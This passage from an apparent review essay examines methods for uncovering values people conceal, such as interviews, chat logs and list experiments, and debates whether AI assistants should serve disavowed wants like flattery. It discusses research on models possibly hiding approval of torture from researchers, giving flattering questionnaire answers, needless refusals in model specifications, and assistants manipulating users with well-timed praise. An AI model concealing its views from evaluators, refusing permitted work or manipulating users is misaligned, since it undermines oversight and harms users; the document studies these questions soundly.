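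Experiments differ on how readily people disclose sensitive information to chatbots. Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues (2026), in *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?*, asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with "Do you ever see or hear things that others don't?" Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 for a doctor in the room, 4.23 for a doctor typing on a computer and 3.85 for a chatbot. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. Many people in the typing-doctor group also seem to have thought the doctor was a machine, since their average agreement with a statement saying so was 5.12 out of 7. The study also measured only imagined disclosure. *Disclose with Care* (2026) had 188 people take part in an actual chatbot interview on a sensitive topic and concluded that oversharing was common. Letting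 participants edit the transcript with an AI's help reduced the identifying details without harming the data.

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either an AI or a human interviewer. The chats were about getting help with their studies, including a time when they had needed help but hadn't asked. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and collected about 65 per cent more text. Coders found no difference in how specific the answers were, but the study was small enough to have missed a difference of up to three-quarters of a point on a five-point scale. The researchers didn't measure whether students revealed more embarrassing things to the AI. Only students talking to the AI skipped questions, so students may find it easier to withhold answers from an AI.

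An AI interviewer may fail to detect that a subject is sensitive. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), people who disclosed little were uncomfortable discussing matters such as discrimination in detail, but they often reported this only in a survey afterwards. People may also agree with a machine out of politeness or convenience. The chatbots in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2026) classified answers during the survey, and their false positives rose slightly because respondents tended to agree with them. If a chatbot summed up Ruth's position as "you value honesty above all", she might well leave it uncorrected.

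These mixed results fit the idea that a question's sensitivity depends on who people think will see their answers. A machine interviewer spares them a human interviewer's disapproval, but its operator may keep the transcript. Anthropic's terms for its interview studies allow it to share responses with outside researchers or journalists if it removes identifying details and respects each participant's choices. Even if Ruth doesn't mind telling a chatbot about her vanity, she might mind a journalist reading about it.

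### Searches and conversations

People are usually alone when they search the internet, and they want an answer, so they have less reason to make themselves look good. The economist Seth Stephens-Davidowitz used search data to study racial prejudice, a subject on which list experiments find almost no underreporting on average. In a 2014 paper, he measured how often people in different parts of the United States searched Google for phrases containing a racial slur. Compared with John Kerry in 2004, Barack Obama did worse in areas where these searches were more common. Stephens-Davidowitz estimated that racial animus had reduced Obama's share of the national vote by about four percentage points.

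Stephens-Davidowitz's method compares areas, so the people who searched for the slur may not be the people who turned against Obama. Some people may also search for a slur out of curiosity. And he had to choose the word in advance.

Chatbot conversations contain more context than searches. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues began with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which Claude's response depended more on judgement than on facts. An AI model then named the values in each conversation without a preset list. It found 3,307 distinct values in Claude's responses and 2,483 in what users wrote.

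This study mostly recorded Claude's values. The researchers inferred these from anything Claude said or chose to do, but to protect users' privacy they counted a human value only if the person stated it. Suppose somebody planning a family reunion writes that it should strengthen family bonds, and also remarks on the cost. The method would record "family bonds", but it wouldn't infer a concern for poorer relatives from the remark about cost. Similarly, if Ruth asked for gentler comments every night for a year, the study wouldn't record that she liked praise unless she said so.

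Even the stated values are hard to interpret. The most common was "authenticity", which came up in 3.8 per cent of conversations, most often in tasks that involved writing marketing material, fiction, or job applications and other career material. Wanting an advertisement to sound authentic doesn't necessarily mean that a person values authenticity in their own life.

Researchers could learn more by inferring values from records of users' behaviour, but using these records is intrusive for the same reason. People type into a search box or a chatbot to get something done, and few expect a stranger to work out what they won't admit to their friends. Removing names is a weak safeguard. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. Huang and colleagues took much more care.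 No human read the conversations, and the system dropped any feature that appeared in only one or a few of them. But dropping these features also removes the rarest values, which are the ones a survey is most likely to have missed.

Researchers who study conversation records still need good questions. Anthropic has given some outside partners a tool called Anthropic Insights, in which Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation, such as whether the assistant ever pushes back on the user. The researchers write those questions. The tool groups similar answers to the open-ended ones, so they can find unexpected themes, but only within the subjects they chose to ask about.

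Records are most useful where they contradict what people say. In *Introducing Anthropic Interviewer*, Anthropic (2025) reported on AI-led interviews with 1,250 professionals about their work. Of these, 65 per cent said AI mainly worked alongside them, while 35 per cent said it mainly did tasks for them. In the company's records of Claude use, the shares were 47 and 49 per cent respectively, with the rest unclassified.

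The figures don't establish that people like to think of themselves as collaborating, though they may. The professionals and the Claude users were different people, and the interview figures were based on counts of people, while the log figures were based on counts of tasks. A teacher could collaborate with AI on most of her lesson plans and still hand it dozens of small jobs. Anthropic also points out that users may rework a response after the chat ends, which wouldn't appear in the log. The gap between survey answers and ChatGPT histories among paid research workers was larger, but that comparison had some of the same problems. A convincing test would interview people and, with their consent, examine their logs.

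The interviews contain some evidence of reluctance. In the general sample of workers, 69 per cent mentioned the stigma of using AI at work. All 125 people in creative jobs wanted to stay in control of what they made, yet many acknowledged that AI sometimes took the lead. One musician said "I hate to admit it" before conceding that the software had most of the control. The adaptive interview revealed this gap between what the musician wanted and did without anyone searching a log.

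### Statements and dilemmas written by machines

A language model can also propose a statement that no participant has written. Sara Fish and colleagues introduced a method for this, generative social choice, in 2023. Participants describe their views in their own words, and the model predicts how strongly each would agree with any new statement. Suppose there are 100 people and room for five statements. The model first searches for a statement that some group of 20 people would all strongly support. The procedure sets those 20 people aside, then repeats the search among the remaining 80, and so on. In a trial with Americans on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, most participants felt the resulting five statements represented them well.

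Unlike the consensus score in the 2023 constitution exercise, generative social choice could represent a fifth of participants who wanted flattery. But its language model predicts people's reactions from what they have written. If everyone who likes flattery has written a paragraph in praise of honesty, the model is unlikely to propose a statement about flattery.

Dilemmas can reveal a different kind of omission, where a document names two values but doesn't settle what to do when they conflict. In 2025, Jifan Zhang and colleagues took the 3,307 values found in Claude's responses and had AI models write requests that set pairs of them against each other. Twelve leading models answered, and their responses diverged significantly in more than 70,000 cases. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) describes the contradictions, ambiguous rules and needless refusals this uncovered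 in the specifications companies write for their models. Even models trained on the same specification disagreed. Strong disagreement between models was a good predictor of a problem in the specification.

For example, a nervous beginner might ask whether to go on with a bad novel. If one model encourages her and another tells her the plot doesn't work, the specification probably lacks guidance on how to trade off kindness and candour. The disagreement gives researchers a question to ask novelists, though it doesn't reveal what novelists want. The method doesn't flag a problem when every model makes the same choice, even if most of the public would object to it. It also started from values that Claude had expressed, so it could miss a value that matters to people but rarely shapes a chatbot's answers.

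Forcing a choice can also create a priority that doesn't exist, as in the Moral Machine. Mahajan and colleagues had 24 models make abstract comparisons between pairs of values and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Between 48 and 100 per cent of the answers were neutral, depending on the model. They also measured how well each model's stated ranking matched the ranking implied by its choices in dilemmas. For one large Llama model, allowing neutral answers in the abstract comparisons raised the correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below, because few decisive choices remained. The 16 values in this test came from Anthropic's and OpenAI's own documents, so the test couldn't reveal a value that both companies had overlooked.

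### Simulated people

Replacing human respondents with a language model would cost even less. A researcher can tell the model to answer as a retired nurse or a young farmer, collect a thousand such answers overnight, and look for subjects that a survey should have covered.

But the model's answers may leave out the same things that people hide. In 2024, Aadesh Salecha and colleagues gave language models a standard personality questionnaire and varied how many questions they asked at once. When there were enough questions to make the purpose apparent, the answers became more flattering, describing someone more outgoing and less anxious. GPT-4's scores shifted by 1.2 standard deviations of human scores, which is very large. The bias appeared in every model they tested and persisted when they reworded the questions.

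Later work suggests that simulations can also fail by being too frank. *InterviewPlayground* compares real interviewees with simulated ones. In both groups, those who disclosed little were especially uncomfortable with sensitive topics, but the simulated ones were more likely to tell the interviewer so. A researcher who practised on simulated people might therefore expect real people to voice their discomfort more often than they do. Earlier, Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people's answers about articles and email addresses but not about stealing bread. Newer models may do better. Even so, a researcher can't tell a model to play a novelist who secretly likes praise without already knowing that such novelists exist.

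### A list experiment on three models

If models give socially desirable answers, a list experiment might get around the problem, as it sometimes does with people. Chupilkin (2026), in *Hidden Topics*, tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. The control list had two true statements, such as "Dolphins are mammals", and two false ones, such as "The Earth is flat". The treatment lists added a claim that torture, mass surveillance, discrimination or a first nuclear strike "can sometimes be justified". Each model saw each list 100 times and reported how many statements it agreed with. Chupilkin also asked about every claim directly, once as a yes-or-no question and once on a scale from 0 to 100:

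| Model | Claims that raised the count | Claims that got a "yes" | Claims that averaged above 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | All four | None | None |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | All four | Surveillance | Surveillance |
| GPT-5 | Surveillance | Surveillance | Surveillance |

Chupilkin interprets the results for Claude and Gemini as hidden approval. For GPT-5, the list found nothing that a direct question would have missed.

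The main difficulty with this interpretation is that everyone knows the right count for the control list is two, so a model that answers "three" when the list includes torture has effectively said that it agrees with the item about torture. A model that wanted to conceal its approval from the researcher would also have reason to answer "two".

Miscounting is another possible explanation. Chupilkin tested for it by adding "The Sun rises in the West", which didn't change the counts and so rules out a simple tendency to give higher numbers for longer lists. But a plainly false statement is easier to leave out of the count than a debatable claim that something "can sometimes be justified". A better check would be to add a harmless claim of the same form, such as "Breaking a promise can sometimes be justified", and test whether the list also produces more agreement with it than a direct question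 does.

The change of format could explain the rest. A model needs to imagine only one exception to agree that something can *sometimes* be justified, and it may treat the claim as a point of logic when it appears among statements about dolphins and the Earth. Asked for a bare "yes" or "no" about torture, it may answer "no" because "yes" would sound like an endorsement. The 0–100 scale is a partial check, and models showed some agreement with more of the claims when they used it. Chupilkin counts only averages above 50 as clear approval, but a rating of 30 out of 100 for torture is still open, partial agreement. The neutral answers that Mahajan and colleagues collected, though from a different task, are further evidence that the available options can change a model's apparent preferences.

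The experiment shows that a single yes-or-no question is a poor way to find out how a model will treat these claims. Safety training may well discourage an explicit "yes" without affecting a count. To find out whether the model is hiding anything, a researcher could ask which statements it counted. If it readily named torture, it probably wasn't hiding anything.

### Which method suits which gap

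| Gap | Adaptive interview | Private records | Machine-written statements and dilemmas | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Possibly, if people trust whoever runs it | Yes, if the behaviour leaves a trace | Only if people can respond privately | No |
| Unacknowledged | Sometimes, by asking about particular occasions | Yes, but the motive stays uncertain | Possibly, if choices contradict stated views | No |
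| Unasked | Yes, near the topics on its plan | Yes, if the analysis allows for surprises | Yes, especially for conflicts between values | Can suggest questions to try on people |
| No settled view | Can help to form one, and may influence it | Can show whether choices are stable over time | Can show whether answers change with the case | No |
| Discarded | No, because someone still has to sort the answers | No, and privacy filters may add to the problem | Yes, if the method reserves room for minorities | No |

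The methods work better in sequence than alone. Interviews and dilemmas can reveal a possible value, but they are a poor way to measure how common it is, because each person gets different questions. If a novelist tells a chatbot that she deletes harsh comments, for example, researchers can write a question about it and put it to a new random sample, anonymously and in the same words for everyone.

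## Whether disavowed dispositions should guide AI systems

Suppose all these methods worked, and researchers comparing anonymous surveys, interviews and chat logs found that people want flattery, status and revenge much more than they say. A company building an AI assistant would then know both what motivates its users and what they think should motivate them, and it would have to decide which to build for.

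### The case for counting hidden motives

The argument for counting disavowed dispositions starts from the premise that people's values are whatever moves them. If Ruth chooses the warmer comments year after year, though her novel suffers somewhat for it, then she values warmth, whatever she tells an interviewer. In *The Elephant in the Brain*, the writer and software engineer Kevin Simler and the economist Robin Hanson argue that such gaps between professed and actual motives are everywhere, and that institutions such as charity, education and religion serve hidden motives alongside their official ones.

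The next premise is that people often disavow a motive only out of politeness. Seliger (2018), in a review also called *The Elephant in the Brain*, quotes the book's explanation that people pursue their own interests while trying not to look selfish, and that a motive is easier to hide from others if one doesn't know about it. Our brains therefore often keep "our conscious minds, in the dark". On this view, when Ruth says she doesn't want praise, she is like someone who says "you shouldn't have" on opening a present, and she would be disappointed if people took her at her word.

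If both premises hold, a system built on professed values will fail the people it serves. Imagine that Ruth says she gives to charity only to do good, so her assistant sends her money anonymously to the most effective charity it can find. She misses getting thank-you letters and seeing her name in the programme, and the following year she gives less.

This is hard to dispute as a prediction, but the first premise is weak because a motive can cause an action without being something the person values. An evolutionary explanation of the motive doesn't show that the person values it. Enjoying praise may have helped Ruth's ancestors find allies, but it doesn't follow that she wants allies, or even that she wants to go on enjoying praise. The second premise is true of only some people. Someone who says "you shouldn't have" usually knows that she wanted the present. People also predicted their own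 scores on implicit tests fairly well once researchers prompted them, so a good question may reveal many hidden motives. If Ruth can learn that she likes flattery, she can also say what she wants done about it.

### Wanting not to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this second kind of answer central to a 1971 essay on free will. Sider defines the terms in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as read a compliment. A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. A second-order volition is the more specific wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act.

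Frankfurt's best-known example is an unwilling drug addict, who takes the drug because he wants it but wishes that desire didn't move him. Frankfurt contrasts him with a "wanton", who doesn't care which of his desires moves him. If Ruth wishes she could hear criticism without closing the window, she resembles the unwilling addict, and an assistant that flatters her caters to a desire she doesn't want to act on.

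Frankfurt was explaining what free will requires, so this argument needs the extra premise that helping a person means helping the will she wants to have. Many people would accept that premise about addiction. But it gives no guidance about users who have never considered whether a chatbot should praise them and wouldn't much care if asked, because they haven't endorsed any preference that could be weighed against their choices.

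A more serious objection is that Ruth may have acquired her second-order desires for the same unflattering reasons as the desires she disavows. Perhaps she wants to be someone who welcomes criticism because her writing group admires such people. Her wish to be rid of her vanity would then be vain too, and it isn't obvious why an assistant should follow the wish and ignore the vanity.

### Why more data will not settle it

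It would be convenient if a long enough record of Ruth's choices could show which side is right. The Bradley–Terry model shows why it can't. Let w be how much she values flattery, b be how strongly flattery pulls her regardless of what she values, and f be how flattering a response is. Then:

r_A − r_B = (w + b)(f_A − f_B) + the difference in everything else

Here are two accounts of Ruth:

| Account | Value, w | Pull, b | Sum | Chance that she picks a response one unit more flattering |
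|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values flattery | +1 | 0 | +1 | 73% |
| Values truth but is weak | −1 | +2 | +1 | 73% |

The two accounts predict the same choices in every comparison she could make. But the first implies that the assistant should flatter her, and the second implies that it shouldn't.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general result. They describe a person as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases. The behaviour is π = p(R). Even an observer who knows π perfectly, and so can predict everything the person will do, cannot rule out any R, because the planner could be one that produces π whatever the reward function is.

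Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation that fits, doesn't help. If a planner p and goals R fit somebody's behaviour, so do −p and −R, a planner that gets everything backwards combined with the opposite goals. The reversed pair takes hardly any more information to describe. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person wants nothing, or that everything she does is exactly what she wants. A sensible account has to specify the size of every bias, including why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conjecture that such an account is more complex than the absurd ones.

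Asking Ruth doesn't solve the problem, because her answers are behaviour too. A researcher can give more weight to what she says on a calm morning than to what she clicks at midnight, but that relies on what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, a belief that no observation can supply about what counts as a mistake. People make such assumptions all the time and often agree on them, which is how they recognise each other's weaknesses. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few modest assumptions and sufficient data would be enough to infer the rest.

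One side of the debate about Ruth therefore assumes that her choices contain few mistakes, and the other assumes that her considered judgement identifies those mistakes. Choosing between these assumptions requires a moral argument.

### Preferences that should not count

Some of what Ruth really wants may have no claim on a system that also serves other people. *Laundering preferences* (Goodin, 2010) begins with the problem that perverse preferences pose for any theory on which society should satisfy as many preferences as possible. If 1,000 sadists would each gain one unit of satisfaction from watching a man suffer, and he would lose 100, a simple sum favours the suffering by 900 units.

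Societies usually deal with this by giving the man rights that rule out certain results, which Goodin calls an output filter. He prefers an input filter, which removes the sadists' pleasure before anyone adds up the total, partly because counting it at all insults the victim. In AI training, a rule against helping with revenge is an output filter, while removing every comparison where an annotator favoured a vengeful answer from the training data would be an input filter.

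Goodin quotes an argument for the filter from the economist John Harsanyi, who holds that we care about satisfying other people's preferences out of human sympathy, and that sympathy can't oblige us to satisfy a preference that clearly conflicts with it. This argument works only for people who count preferences out of sympathy. Those who count them out of respect for individual choice need a different reason, and Goodin suggests that they could agree to give up their own meddlesome preferences if everybody else did the same.

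Harsanyi's argument doesn't depend on disavowal, since it applies to sadists who are proud of their sadism as much as to those who deny it. It also applies differently to Ruth's three hidden wants. Flattery mostly affects Ruth herself. Status is partly a contest, so an assistant that helped everyone outrank their neighbours would achieve nothing overall. Revenge hurts somebody, but much of it is a mixture of antisocial preference and punishment for breaking a social norm. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes the two, defining antisocial preferences as a willingness to make others worse off even if it makes oneself worse off too.

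Goodin also offers reasons for laundering that come from the person's own preferences. One is a second-order preference of the kind Frankfurt describes. Another is that some desires make sense only if a deeper one is satisfied. A nation gains nothing when its own colony grants it diplomatic recognition, and a sadist who enjoys humiliating people needs them to have dignity to lose. Flattery may work the same way. If Ruth enjoys praise because it suggests that her chapter is good, she needs a critic who would have told her if it was bad, and a chatbot that praises everybody can't give her what she wants. This argument won't persuade someone who enjoys compliments even from a machine that compliments everyone.

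Finally, Goodin thinks people have several sets of preferences and use different ones in different roles, so he doubts that public-spirited views are just a mask. Voters, for example, seem to reward governments more for improvements in the national economy than in their own finances, even in a secret ballot. Self-interested voters might also treat the national economy as a sign of the government's competence, so the evidence is suggestive at best. But if Goodin is right, Ruth's professed respect for honest critics is as much a part of her as her taste for praise.

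### What a better-informed person would want

A system could try to work out what Ruth would want under better conditions, instead of choosing between what she does and what she says. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, Harsanyi distinguishes people's actual preferences from their informed ones and considers drug addiction as a test case. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a much more ambitious version as the starting point for a superintelligent AI. The AI would estimate what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to who they wish they were and had developed further together. It would act where those wishes agreed.

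In Yudkowsky's simplest example, a man called Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in one sense he wants box B. In another example, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes murder is wrong, so killing Steve would not help Fred. In a third, Fred says Steve must die because Steve hurts people, but Fred's real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing. Yudkowsky would disregard the decision to kill, because Fred would be horrified by it if he became more like the person he hopes to be.

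Yudkowsky sets two limits on this idea, which could otherwise seem to license overruling people. He would require a system to be much more certain before it acts in the name of people's future selves than before it prevents something they would regret. He also warns people helping a friend not to go beyond what the friend would readily agree to once it was explained. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". A cautious helper could show Ruth that she keeps deleting the harsh comments and ask whether she wants that to change.

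Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, doubts that there is a single better-informed self to consult. In a hypothetical case, an altruist learns that a novel containing no falsehoods would turn him into an egoist, as it does most of its readers. If his ideal self has read everything, it has read this novel and is glad it did. It is unclear whether the novel enlightened or corrupted him, because there is no independent fact about his values to check.

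Letting a person choose the procedure for idealising his values doesn't settle which procedure is right. If his present self chooses, any mistake in his current outlook goes uncorrected, and his ideal self can't choose until somebody has decided how to idealise him. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and can treat their imagined better selves as advisers they are free to ignore.

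He grants that the possible selves may agree on a lot. For example, none of his own plausible selves would devote themselves to torturing cats. Ruth's possible selves would probably all reject most revenge, but they could easily disagree about flattery. One who had read every great novel might want ruthless criticism, and another who had vividly imagined years of lonely drafting might want encouragement. A company that claimed to know which self was the real Ruth would be making that choice for her.

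### Two hard cases

Daniel lives in a country where most people despise homosexuality. He is attracted to men, denies it and wishes that it would stop. Helen hires staff for a large firm. She believes in treating applicants equally, but her record shows that she favours white candidates over equally qualified black ones. Here is how the different standards would treat them:

| What the system counts | Daniel's attraction | Helen's favouritism |
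|---|---|---|
| Whatever moves people | Counts | Counts |
| What people endorse now | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Whatever doesn't harm others | Counts | Doesn't count |
| What people would endorse if better informed | Probably counts | Probably doesn't count |

The first two standards treat Daniel and Helen the same way, so each goes badly wrong for one of them. A system that serves whatever motivates people will learn from Helen to rank applicants by race. One that serves only what people endorse will help Daniel fight an attraction that harms nobody.

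The cases should be separated by the person's reason for disowning the disposition. Black applicants lose jobs because of Helen's favouritism whether or not anyone disapproves of it, whereas Daniel suffers greatly for his attraction mainly because his neighbours are hostile. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people may adapt their preferences to constrained circumstances, and Daniel's wish to be rid of his attraction could be such an adaptation. Asking whether each person would still disown the disposition if nobody disapproved of it may not separate the cases. Daniel might well not, but Helen might not either in a society where nobody minded racial favouritism, as the history of openly racist societies suggests.

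Daniel may also have a religious objection that he would keep in a tolerant country. Asking what he would endorse if he were better informed is unreliable here, because the answer depends on which of his beliefs the extrapolation is allowed to change. An extrapolation in which he grows up further among his present neighbours may reproduce their hostility, and one that removes his faith may describe somebody else. Yudkowsky's advice about friends is a better guide. An assistant can give Daniel accurate information and decline to call his attraction a defect, without telling him what he really wants.

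Helen might say that she doesn't favour anyone by race and just likes colleagues she gets on with. That sounds like a personal preference, but she may get on with them because of what she thinks other groups deserve. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) treats personal preferences based on external ones, meaning preferences about how other people should fare, as a separate category of objectionable preference. A system that removed only explicit mentions of race would miss them. And if Helen decided on reflection that she was happy to favour white applicants, Frankfurt's standard would no longer exclude her favouritism, but it would still harm the other applicants.

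### Predicting a disposition without serving it

A middle position is that disavowed dispositions should inform a system's predictions about people without becoming its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann's result supports this distinction by showing that even a perfect prediction of people's behaviour does not determine their goals. An assistant that expects Ruth to close the window when she meets harsh criticism could begin with accurate praise and raise one problem at a time, but its goal would still be for her to learn that chapter three drags. A hiring tool that expects Helen to favour white applicants could hide names and photographs until she has scored their work.

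This answers much of the case for hidden motives. The assistant that gave away Ruth's money anonymously failed because it made a bad prediction. It could have arranged a thank-you letter without treating her vanity as the purpose of charity.

However, the middle position works better as a default that the person can change than as a permanent rule, which would always treat Daniel's attraction as an obstacle to plan around. If Daniel comes to accept his attraction, or Ruth decides that she writes for pleasure and would like some compliments, the disposition is no longer disavowed and the assistant can help with it. Nobody should be able to change the default for a disposition like Helen's, because doing so would harm the applicants.

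The main objection is that knowledge of people's weaknesses makes them easier to manipulate. An assistant with information about when Ruth most craves praise can praise her then to keep her reading, or just before asking her to renew her subscription. Companies have a reason to do this, since users rated an AI more highly when it took their side. Li reports a related worry that systems trained on preferences without the reasons behind them may adopt norms that come from manipulation or addiction.

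Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system may be manipulating a person when it pushes her towards situations in which she acts very badly by the standard of her own reward function. But her behaviour can't reveal that function. A well-timed compliment exploits Ruth if she values truth but is weak, and serves her well if she simply values flattery. A company that profits from the compliment can claim that she values flattery, and no amount of data will prove it wrong.

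Companies should therefore not be the only ones who choose the account. An assistant could tell Ruth what it has inferred about her, let her correct or delete it, and use it only for purposes she has accepted. These measures would protect Daniel less, because the inference itself is dangerous. A suggestive recommendation on a shared screen, a leak or a police request could expose him, so the safest system would never try to infer his attraction.

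Many design decisions don't require knowledge about individual users. A developer who learns from a list experiment that a third of users like flattery, but not which ones, can check the training data for flattery and test whether the finished model still tells people when their work is poor.
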